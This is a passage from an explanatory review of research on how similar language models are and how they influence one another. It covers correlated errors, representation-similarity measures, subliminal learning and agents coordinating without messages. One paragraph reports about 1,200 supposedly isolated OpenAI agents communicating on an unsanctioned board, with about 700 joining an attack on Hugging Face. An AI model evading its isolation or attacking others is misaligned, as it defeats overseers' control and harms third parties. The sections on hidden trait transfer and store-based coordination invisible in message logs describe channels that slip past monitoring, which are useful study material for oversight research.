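Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. If an analyst has only the chosen answers, each chosen option gets a probability of 1, and the formula reduces to the calculation above.

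CAPA corrects two faults in an older measure called error consistency. Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, so two models that get every question wrong in different ways receive a perfect score. It also does not account for confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA's observed agreement for that question is 0.50 rather than zero.

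Because CAPA uses probabilities, though, a low score can mean that the models are unsure rather than different. Two identical copies of a model that gives 25% to each of four options on every question have observed and expected agreement of 0.25, so their CAPA is zero.

A positive score does not require similar training either, because the expected agreement assumes that a model is as likely to fail on one question as on any other. Suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the hard half each model is right 60% of the time. Their accuracy is still 80%, but they now agree on 70.7% of questions and score 0.15, even if their errors on each hard question are independent. If each hard question also has one tempting wrong option that both models choose whenever they err, agreement rises to 76% and the score to 0.31. A person and a language model could also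 reach 0.31 if they found the same questions hard and chose the same wrong options.

Goel and colleagues checked for this problem and found that similarity increased only slightly on harder questions. Difficulty therefore probably does not explain the differences they report between weaker and stronger models, but it may still account for part of any single score.

### How often models make the same mistakes

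Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards, where every model had answered the same multiple-choice questions on its own. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs of models agreed on 42.3% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed on 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random rate.

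This measure captures only part of the similarity between two models. If two models are each 80% accurate and err independently, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. Even if they always chose the same wrong option, they would agree on at most 68% of questions. To agree on 75%, they must tend to fail on the same questions.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models make the most similar mistakes. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors was about 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm, where sharing a developer was associated with an increase of only 2.2 points. These factors left between about 40% and two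 thirds of the variation unexplained.

The agreement between some pairs of models is hard to explain from public information. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of all questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. By comparison, the figure was 97% for two Llama models from Meta, one of which appears to build on the other's text-only family. Agreement as close as 99.87% suggests a common origin, or perhaps a mistake in the records, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

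The link between accuracy and similar mistakes also appears across developers. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from different developers, which reduces the chance that one model learned directly from the other. CAPA was higher among more accurate models on both sets of questions. The trend was stronger for instruction-tuned models, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to avoid it. Both studies appeared in the first half of 2025, so they do not show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models released since.

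Kim and colleagues found similar dependence when models gave ratings instead of choosing options. They asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings, and correlated what remained. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Some of this correlation could come from the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé unusually low, both models appear to overrate it.

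Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The firms exchanged no information, but someone who saw only the rejections might suspect that they had. Kim and colleagues note that some exclusion may be reasonable, because some résumés may be a poor fit for the job.

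The same dependence can look like favouritism when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, scores rose with CAPA even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65). A judge can mark a wrong answer as correct because it would have made the same mistake, without receiving any message from the model that wrote it.

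An experiment on interaction can use the same models working alone as its baseline. Suppose two models have a chance-corrected score of 0.28 when they answer separately and 0.35 when they discuss each question first. Only the difference of 0.07 could come from the discussion. Discussion might also make both models more accurate, so the researcher would have to recalculate the expected agreement for each condition. The researcher would also have to repeat the runs to check that the difference exceeds sampling error.

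### Comparing hidden states on the same inputs

Similar mistakes suggest similar internal mechanisms, as earlier work cited by Goel and colleagues argues, but they don't prove it. A lookup table of a model's answers would reproduce all the model's mistakes without having any of its hidden states. To test whether two networks have the same geometry of concepts, researchers give both the same inputs, or matching ones such as a photograph and its caption, and compare the hidden states directly.

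Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities. For n inputs, the analyst takes the inner product of every pair of hidden states in network A, which gives an n-by-n table K. Network B gives a second table, L. After centring both tables so that each row and column averages zero, the analyst computes

CKA = Σ K L / √( Σ K² × Σ L² ),

where each sum runs over all cells. The result is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern. The networks can have different numbers of units, because both tables are n by n.

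Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each input, the analyst lists the k other inputs whose hidden states are closest to its own in A, does the same in B, and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. The measure ignores how far away the neighbours are. If the two nearest neighbours of "cat" are "dog" and "rabbit" in one network and "dog" and "lion" in the other, the overlap is one half.

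In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT used such measures to argue for what they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a common statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. Their evidence included rising similarity between the representations of language models given captions and vision models given the matching images.

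*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One reason is that wider networks have hidden states with more dimensions, and chance similarity rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. For two sets of independent random activations with d dimensions and n inputs, CKA averages about d/(n + d). The ratio d/n in the paper's comparisons ran from 0.19 to 8, which would correspond to chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but not zero. Mutual nearest neighbours is much less affected, with an expected chance overlap of k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

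The other reason is that researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to search. This causes the same problem as a search over many lags.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which of B's hidden states went with which input. They repeated the whole search over layers on each shuffle and found the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

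(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the real score s is below τ. If a raw score of 0.50 has a threshold of 0.45, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.09. The formula resembles the one for chance-corrected agreement, but it subtracts a high value from the chance distribution instead of the average.

They then repeated the MIT comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, linear CKA rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45. It also reduced the correlation for Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, from 0.89 to 0.39, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. These correlations measure how closely similarity follows capability, not how similar the networks are.

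After calibration, the evidence for convergence remained for neighbourhoods but became much weaker for overall geometry. A version of CKA that responds only to small distances also showed no alignment. Gröger and colleagues concluded that more capable networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods. A comparison between video models and language models gave a similar result, but only the larger video models showed the trend.

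EPFL's news article *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) presents the finding as evidence that AI systems do not converge towards one universal representation in the way many had imagined. The paper supports a narrower claim, since a correlation of 0.45 still leaves room for some global convergence. Maria Brbić, who heads the laboratory, says the MIT researchers responded constructively. A later paper on the same question, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), applies the calibration to every measure it considers.

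Calibration rules out chance, but it does not show that training produced the similarity. Two networks given the same photographs may both separate bright pictures from dark ones because the pixels differ so much, and even an untrained network could preserve that difference. Comparisons between images and captions are more convincing because the two networks' inputs share no pixels or words. The inputs still describe the same scenes, so a match shows that both networks extract some of the same content, but not that either influenced the other. Two of the five families of vision models also come from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, so some similarity between those two families and language models is unsurprising.

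Two networks can also share information unequally. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *An approach to identify the most semantically informative deep representations*, use a measure called information imbalance to detect this. For each item, they find its nearest neighbour in representation A and see where that neighbour ranks by distance in representation B:

Δ(A→B) = 2/(N − 1) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A.

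The value is near 0 if A's neighbours are also B's neighbours and near 1 if A provides no information about B. The value from A to B can differ from the value from B to A.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, was given translated sentences in one language at a time. In its middle and later layers, the imbalance from English to Spanish was about 0.2. In a sample of 2,000 sentences, a value of 0.2 means that a sentence's nearest neighbour in English ranked about 200th in Spanish on average, compared with about 1,000th by chance. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached about 0.3. For German and Hungarian, DeepSeek-V3's lowest value was 0.5, and shuffling the sentence pairs gave a value of 1 at every layer.

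The translation results compare one network with itself in two languages, so they are not evidence that two networks share a representation. Acevedo and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3's hidden states for captions with those of vision models for the matching images. The caption representations helped predict the image representations, but the amount of information differed between the two directions and depended on the model. A symmetric score such as CKA would not show the difference between directions.

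### What makes representations similar

Comparisons of finished models cannot separate the effects of training data, task, architecture and size, because these usually vary together. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied two of these factors directly by training pairs of small models with the same architecture and controlling how much the training overlapped within each pair. The models included image classifiers, variational autoencoders that generate images, and small language models.

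Li and colleagues varied data overlap by giving both models in a pair the same kinds of examples but changing the share of identical ones from none to all. The similarity of the models' representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), generally rose with the overlap, both on test data like the training data and on unfamiliar data. Some of the variational autoencoders were exceptions, which Li and colleagues attribute to those models' small size.

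Varying the task was harder, because models trained on different tasks usually have different training data too. Li and colleagues created a set of images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. Both models in a pair trained on the same images, and only the labels varied. At the lowest overlap, one model learned to name shapes and the other digits. At intermediate levels, the two tasks shared one attribute. For example, one model learned shape and digit while the other learned shape and colour. At the highest overlap, both learned shape, digit and colour. CKA rose with task overlap.

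In another set of experiments, data and task overlap increased together. Similarity usually rose, but it fell among image classifiers trained on the standard collections CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet when they were tested on familiar kinds of images. The general result therefore has exceptions even in small, controlled models.

Li and colleagues also computed mutual information between the amount of overlap and the CKA score. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for both together. These values measure how well overlap predicts similarity across experiments, not how much information two models share. They don't measure the size of the effect, since a tiny but perfectly regular increase in CKA could give a high value. The experiments behind the three values also used partly different datasets and numbers of overlap levels, so the order of the values is weak evidence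 that task overlap matters more than data overlap.

Uncalibrated CKA is less of a problem here than in comparisons across model sizes, because partners always had the same architecture. But in the experiment with coloured shapes, the number of labels rose from 8 or 10 to 800 as the tasks became more alike. A network that must distinguish 800 classes probably spreads its activity over more directions, which could raise CKA by chance, and calibration would test this. The models were also far smaller than commercial language models, so the experiments show that overlap can cause similarity but don't measure how much of the similarity between today's models it explains.

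### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning provides a different kind of evidence about shared internal representations. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a "teacher" model with a preference for cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those sequences then names cats as its favourite animal more often. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

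Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

1. They gave the teacher an instruction to love a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They removed every response that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000.
3. They trained the student on these responses without showing it the instruction about the animal.
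4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, with 100 answers to each, and counted how often the animal's name appeared.

With wolves as the animal and Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, the rate rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% in the best version of the standard setup.

The usual explanation for why a common starting point matters, which goes back to Cloud and colleagues, is that training a student to match one of the teacher's outputs changes weights that also affect other outputs. Consider a network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, both initially zero. Its cat score is w₁, and its number score is w₁ + w₂. Training gives the teacher a preference for cats by raising w₁ to 0.1, which also raises its number score to 0.1. A student with the same starting point then learns to match only the teacher's number score. Gradient descent, the standard training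 method, changes both weights equally, so each becomes 0.05. The student's number score now matches the teacher's, and its cat score has also risen to 0.05.

A student could instead compute its number score as w₂ − w₁. Gradient descent would then reach the same score of 0.1 by changing w₁ to −0.05 and w₂ to 0.05. This student would match the teacher's numbers exactly, but its cat score would fall. Training on the numbers transfers the preference only if each score depends on the weights in the same way in both networks. In a large network, the starting weights determine much of this dependence.

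The general argument uses a matrix J that describes how the number outputs change with the weights. If the teacher's weights move by a small amount a, its number outputs change by Ja. A student with the same starting weights that takes one small gradient step to match them moves in the direction JᵀJa. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

aᵀJᵀJa = |Ja|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore points partly in the direction of the teacher's change, or at right angles to it, whatever inputs the training uses. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step towards a preference, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot reduce that preference. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces the first J, and the product can be negative.

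This argument gives the direction of the overlap but not its size, which can be zero or too small to notice. It considers one training step on exact outputs, while real training takes many steps on sampled numbers. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the teacher had the same weights as the student and got its preference from an instruction, so the argument applies to them only by analogy.

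Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained most students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a restricted set of changes. The method's rank controls how complex those changes can be. For wolves, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, below the starting rate, then peaked at 50.4% at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and those for eagles at rank 64, while preferences for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

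The effect also depended on the instructions in the prompt. Qwen's default instructions identify the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Students trained with these instructions at rank 32 named wolves 50.4% of the time when the instructions were present and 12.9% when they were absent. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by activating the added weights only while the model processed the word "Qwen". Activating them everywhere else had very little effect. The student had learned a response to part of its prompt more than a general preference for an animal.

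Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, and their results support this for the open models they tested. However, Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's training service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service changes the weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether LoRA also explains those effects.

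Despite this fragility, subliminal learning can be stronger evidence of shared internals than a correlation between outputs, which can arise because two models receive the same question. In subliminal learning, the researcher changes the teacher's preference and observes a related change in the student, even though the training data never state the preference. A student from another base model serves as the control. If it trains on the same numbers and does not acquire the preference, the numbers cannot simply contain a hidden hint that any capable model would learn. The difference must depend on how each network links numbers with animals.

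Transfer between models points to shared internal representations only when what transfers is absent from the training data. Goel and colleagues studied larger models trained on a smaller model's answers, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. In this case the transferred knowledge was in the answers, and differences between the models helped because the larger model lacked that knowledge.

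A failed transfer is also weak evidence that two models have different representations. Nief and colleagues found no effect with Llama 3.1 even though the teacher and student were the same model and therefore had identical representations. A successful transfer doesn't show that independently trained networks converge, either. The teacher and student usually share internal links because they began as copies, which the researchers knew before the experiment.

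The mechanism also requires training that changes the student's weights in response to the teacher's outputs, whereas two deployed models that exchange messages normally keep their weights fixed. A list of numbers in a conversation can change the recipient's hidden state and its next reply, but this is ordinary influence through context, and the gradient argument does not apply. Subliminal learning matters for a study of conversation mainly when one of the models was previously trained on the other's outputs. If a researcher pools many such pairs, some with cat-loving teachers and some with wolf-loving ones, the partners' favourite animals will be statistically dependent even when every model is asked the same question separately. The transcripts of their later conversations would not record the cause, so the researcher would also need the models' training histories.

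## Language models that coordinate without exchanging messages

Agents can affect each other during a task without exchanging messages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied this with a guessing game that psychologists had already used with human groups. Ten agents, all copies of one language model, each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. No agent sees another's guess or knows how many agents there are. After each round, all ten receive the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

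The game is hard because agents that all make the same guess can keep missing the target. On the paper's project page, Riedl (2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If every agent guesses 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If every agent then guesses 6, the sum is 60, which is too high, and the group can alternate between the two indefinitely. To hit 55, some agents must guess higher than others, but nothing tells them which ones should.

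Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt recommended binary search, in which an agent guesses the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who works on quantum computers. The third prompt kept the personas and asked each agent to think about what the others might guess and choose a number that complements theirs. Riedl calls this the "theory of mind" prompt, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

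### How shared feedback couples the agents

An agent's context in this game consists of its instructions, its own earlier guesses and the feedback so far. The feedback is a common cause of all ten next guesses. It also depends on the previous guesses, so it carries influence from every agent to every other, but at most one bit per round.

Two simple programs show that this is enough to produce strong dependence. Suppose the target is 7 and each program starts by guessing 2 or 4 at random. The sum is 4, 6 or 8, so the feedback is "too high" only if both guessed 4, which happens in a quarter of games. In the next round, each program guesses 2 after "too high" and 4 after "too low". Their second guesses always match, so over many games the correlation between them is 1 and the mutual information is 0.81 bits. The mutual information falls to zero once the analyst conditions on the feedback. Each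 program responds only to the feedback and has no model of the other.

Language models respond to the feedback more strongly than people do. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, ran the game with groups of 2 to 17 agents and compared them with human groups of the same sizes. In half the games, the feedback also gave the size of the error. An ideal group would then correct its total by the full error, a slope of −1. The average slope was −0.77 for people and −1.39 for language models. A human group that was 20 above the target would tend to end up about 5 above it, and a group of language models about 8 below. Because the models overshoot, they receive the opposite feedback and swing back.

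Each swing makes one round's error informative about the next and moves the agents' guesses together. Maini and colleagues gave each agent its own random seed wherever the model allowed it, so common random numbers are an unlikely explanation. Groups that mixed different language models changed their guesses just as often, which suggests that the agents don't need identical networks to behave this way. In games with numerical feedback, no language model kept the same number throughout, but 19% of players in large human groups did, which left fewer people to adjust.

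### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Riedl wanted to know whether a group has structure beyond what its individual members show. His measures start from time-delayed mutual information, I(X_t; X_{t+ℓ}), between a system's current state and its state ℓ rounds later. If a group's error alternates between too high and too low, the mutual information at a delay of one round is 1 bit, because each error determines the next.

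Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, then asks how two sources X₁ and X₂ provide information about a target Y. It divides the total into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + U₁ + U₂ + Syn

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source alone, unique information (U₁ or U₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. The information from X₁ alone is therefore I(X₁;Y) = Red + U₁, and the information from X₂ alone is I(X₂;Y) = Red + U₂.

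If both sources show the same fair coin toss and Y repeats it, the one bit is redundant. If Y repeats X₁, and X₂ is an unrelated coin, the bit is unique to X₁. The standard example of synergy is XOR, or "exclusive or", the rule in James and colleagues' coin-toss example:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the two sources are fair coins, neither one alone helps to predict Y, but together they determine it. The redundant and unique information is therefore zero, and the synergy is 1 bit.

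In less extreme cases, mutual information gives three equations for four unknowns, so an analyst has to define one of the unknowns separately. Riedl uses Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy. For each value of Y, it takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the sources provide about that value, then averages these amounts over all values.

By this definition, the two thermostat-like programs have synergy. Their first guesses together provide 0.81 bits of information about their second guesses, and either first guess alone provides 0.31 bits. The redundancy is 0.31 bits, the unique parts are zero, and the synergy is the remaining 0.50 bits. The synergy arises because the feedback depends on the sum of the two guesses and both programs respond to the feedback as instructed.

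The definition can assign synergy even to programs that have no connection, because it compares only amounts of information, not what the information is about. Suppose two isolated programs each stay "high" or "low" for long stretches and switch at random times. Each program's present state provides almost 1 bit about the pair's next state, because it predicts that program's own next state. These two bits are different, but the definition counts them as the same redundant bit. Together, the two present states provide almost 2 bits, so almost 1 bit is left over and is counted as synergy. Whether this affects a study depends on whether its surrogate data preserve each program's persistence.

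### The three tests

Riedl first subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess, so with ten agents and a target of 55, a guess of 7 becomes +1.5. The sum of these deviations is the group's error, V. He then splits each variable's values into a higher and a lower half and uses a delay of one round.

The practical criterion asks whether the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents do separately:

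S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

The sum runs over all agents k. A positive score indicates synergy, but redundancy lowers the score because the formula subtracts the same information once for every agent that carries it. If ten agents alternate between high and low in unison, the current error provides 1 bit about the next error, and so does each agent's current value, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

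Emergence capacity applies partial information decomposition to two agents at a time. The sources are their current guesses, and the target is their pair of next guesses:

I(X_{i,t}, X_{j,t}; (X_{i,t+1}, X_{j,t+1})) = Red + U_i + U_j + Syn

The group's score is the median synergy over all pairs.

The coalition test measures how well three agents together predict the group's error, and how much they add to the best pair among them:

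I₃ = I(X_{i,t}, X_{j,t}, X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

G₃ = I₃ − the largest value for any two of the three

Riedl again takes the median over all sets of three agents. A high I₃ means that three agents' guesses together predict the error well. A positive G₃ means that they predict it better than the guesses of any two of those agents.

Riedl compares each score with two kinds of surrogates. One, the row shuffle, randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents. The group's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role, so a difference from these surrogates suggests that particular agents have their own roles.

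The paper gives two descriptions of the column surrogates, which alter the order in time. The main text describes time shifts that preserve each agent's own pattern but misalign the agents with each other. The appendix describes cutting the record into blocks of two rounds and reordering the blocks in the same way for all agents. This keeps each round's guesses together but breaks up the sequence of rounds. A real group's score can then differ from its surrogates' scores, in either direction, because of an oscillation that comes entirely from the shared feedback or because of persistence in agents that don't affect each other. The main results use the reordered blocks, so they are evidence of a pattern in time more than of interaction between agents.

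### A strong combined result from weak single groups

For the practical criterion, Riedl removed linear time trends and subtracted the median surrogate score from each group's score. Across groups, the corrected scores tended to be above zero under every prompt. Wilcoxon tests gave p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the plain prompt, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ for personas and 0.02 for the prompt to think about others.

The differences are small, with a median corrected score of 0.073 bits and more than a quarter of groups below zero. A positive corrected score doesn't mean that the group met the original criterion. With two halves, the error has at most 1 bit of entropy, so S cannot exceed 1 bit. The highest corrected score, 4.88 bits, is therefore possible only if that group's surrogates scored far below zero. The test shows that real groups tend to score higher than their shuffled versions, which can be true even when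 both scores are negative.

When Riedl tested the 600 groups one by one, about 21 (3.5%) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance. Yet when he combined all the p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and for each prompt separately.

Both results can be correct, because Fisher's method uses every p-value, not just the small ones. It sums −2 ln p over the groups. If no group differs from its surrogates, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each group contributes 2 on average, so the expected total for 200 groups is 400. A total of about 680 gives a combined p-value of 10⁻¹⁶. If every group had p = 0.18, the total would be 686, even though no group had a p-value below 0.05.

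The few significant groups could not have produced Riedl's result by themselves. With 200 surrogates, the smallest p-value is 1/201, which contributes 10.6. Seven such groups, 3.5% of 200, would contribute 74. The rest must come from a large number of groups that score somewhat higher than most of their surrogates, but rarely higher than 95% of them. (This assumes the formula for p-values given earlier, which never produces zero. If a program records p = 0 whenever no surrogate reaches the real score, one such group makes the combined p-value zero whatever the others show.)

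The combined test therefore supports a claim about the whole collection of groups and cannot identify any particular group as coordinated. It also magnifies any small bias the surrogates share. If reordering the rounds slightly lowers every group's score for a reason unrelated to coordination, combining hundreds of groups will produce a tiny p-value.

Results from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, show that the share of significant groups reveals little. Its share was 3.3%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's, but its combined p-value was 1. A value so close to 1 is a sign that the surrogates don't match the real groups, since under a correct null distribution the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Most of the Llama groups were stuck in oscillation. Agents that oscillate together are highly redundant, which would push their scores below those of their surrogates.

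Groups stop when they reach the target, so their records also differ in length. When Riedl used only the first 15 rounds, the combined p-value rose to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. With the first 10 rounds, only the prompt to think about others still gave a significant result (p = 0.028). Shorter records contain less information, so some weakening was to be expected.

Emergence capacity does not have the same tension, since about 32% of groups were individually significant, far more than chance would produce. But this measure can indicate synergy between isolated programs, and its results depend heavily on the baseline. When Riedl divided the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed linear trends, the plain and persona prompts gave significant results and the prompt to think about others did not (p = 0.991). When he then subtracted the behaviour of a simple program that follows binary search and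 ignores other agents, only the prompt to think about others gave a significant result (p = 0.025).

Riedl regards the binary-search baseline as the stricter test because it removes what agents would do if each simply followed the feedback. This reasonable argument implies that independent feedback-following may explain the capacity found under the other two prompts. But the baseline is deterministic, while real agents vary their guesses at random. Feedback passes that variation on to the whole group, so subtracting the baseline may not remove all the coupling that feedback causes.

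### The prompt to think about others

The prompts differed most clearly in I₃, the information that three agents provide about the group's next error. After correction, I₃ was significantly above zero when agents were prompted to think about others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), but not with the plain prompt (p = 0.974) or personas (p = 0.846). Riedl concludes that prompting agents to think about others moves groups from disorder to stable coordination.

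Most of the added information was redundant. G₃ was around zero under this prompt, so three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair among them. Riedl compares the result to "mean field" coupling in physics, in which each particle responds to the average of all the others rather than to particular neighbours. The agents see only group feedback, so they align with the group's total and form no separate links with each other.

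The project page overstates the paper's results when it says that the prompt produces strong and sustained emergence capacity. In the paper, 18% of groups showed significant capacity under this prompt, compared with 37% under the plain prompt and 44% with personas. The practical criterion also gave its weakest result under this prompt. The prompt instead increased both alignment with the group's total and stable differences between agents in how high they guessed.

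The prompt did not make GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014 for the interaction). Evidence that the prompt improved performance indirectly, by increasing synergy, was borderline (p = 0.053). It is hard to link these measures to success because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop measurable patterns. Riedl tried to correct for this by measuring synergy and redundancy only in the first ten rounds.

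These differences cannot reflect how similar the agents' concepts are, because all ten agents are copies of one network with the same weights and so have the same geometry of concepts under every prompt. Yet I₃ was above zero under only one prompt. Riedl also did not record hidden states, so the experiment does not show whether the agents' internal activity moved together.

The agents' written reasoning under the third prompt gives more reason to suspect mutual prediction, because it contains guesses about the other agents. One agent chose 6 because others might pick 4 or 5 and someone else might pick 7 or 8. Another expected clever partners to guess 8 and 10, on either side of its own 9. But the prompt asked for this kind of reasoning, which alone doesn't show that the predictions were accurate or that they improved the group's guesses.

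Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness. He treats it as a structural property of how parts relate to a whole and notes that it also occurs in simple learning agents and in models of contagion.

### Results for other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and 100 groups per prompt:

| Model | Success: plain / persona / think about others | Practical criterion, combined p | I₃, combined p |
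|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | 1.000 | below 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | 0.015 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | 0.662 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3 | 51% / 71% / 58% | 0.00024 | 1.000 |

The combined test for emergence capacity was significant for all four. Results for the practical criterion were less consistent. For Gemini, the combined test of that criterion was not significant, but the Wilcoxon test gave very low p-values for both prompts with personas.

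On the I₃ measure, three agents' guesses predicted the group's error in groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents, which usually failed, but not in groups of Qwen3 agents, which solved more than half of their games. A group stuck in a regular oscillation is easy to predict, so high I₃ alone does not show useful coordination.

Qwen3 failed differently. It is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers, and some of its agents never finished. An agent would work out that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, find no whole number between them, and reread its instructions repeatedly. Its reasoning did not account for changes in the other agents' guesses. Other agents did consider these changes but could not settle on what the rest of the group was doing. Riedl reduced the problem by instructing agents to repeat their last guess after more than one re-evaluation.

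### Coordination through a shared memory store

Agents can also coordinate through files or storage that nobody set up for communication. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

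Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler case under controlled conditions in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. In each run, four copies of one model received short arithmetic tasks and a store where they could save and read notes. The instructions presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the result by a number called C_A that it did not have. Another agent could compute C_A, which is 39, from the digits of 659838, but did not have the first agent's number.

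The run went as follows:

1. All four agents listed the contents of the store and found it empty.
2. Each saved its own result, and the two with linked tasks used the names in their instructions, C_A and C_B.
3. The two agents listed the contents again, saw the missing name and read the value.
4. Each submitted the correct answer, 34 × 39 = 1,326.

The agents sent no messages, so a message transcript would be empty even though their answers depended on each other. They coordinated through the store, so an analyst would need its log to see how they reached the same answer.

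In a control condition, the agents received the same instructions and commands, but each could see only its own notes. A second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, and both versions included this control. When linked agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared a store, both gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores, there were no runs in either version in which both agents answered correctly. This is much more direct evidence of influence than a time-delayed correlation, because the researchers removed the channel and left everything else unchanged.

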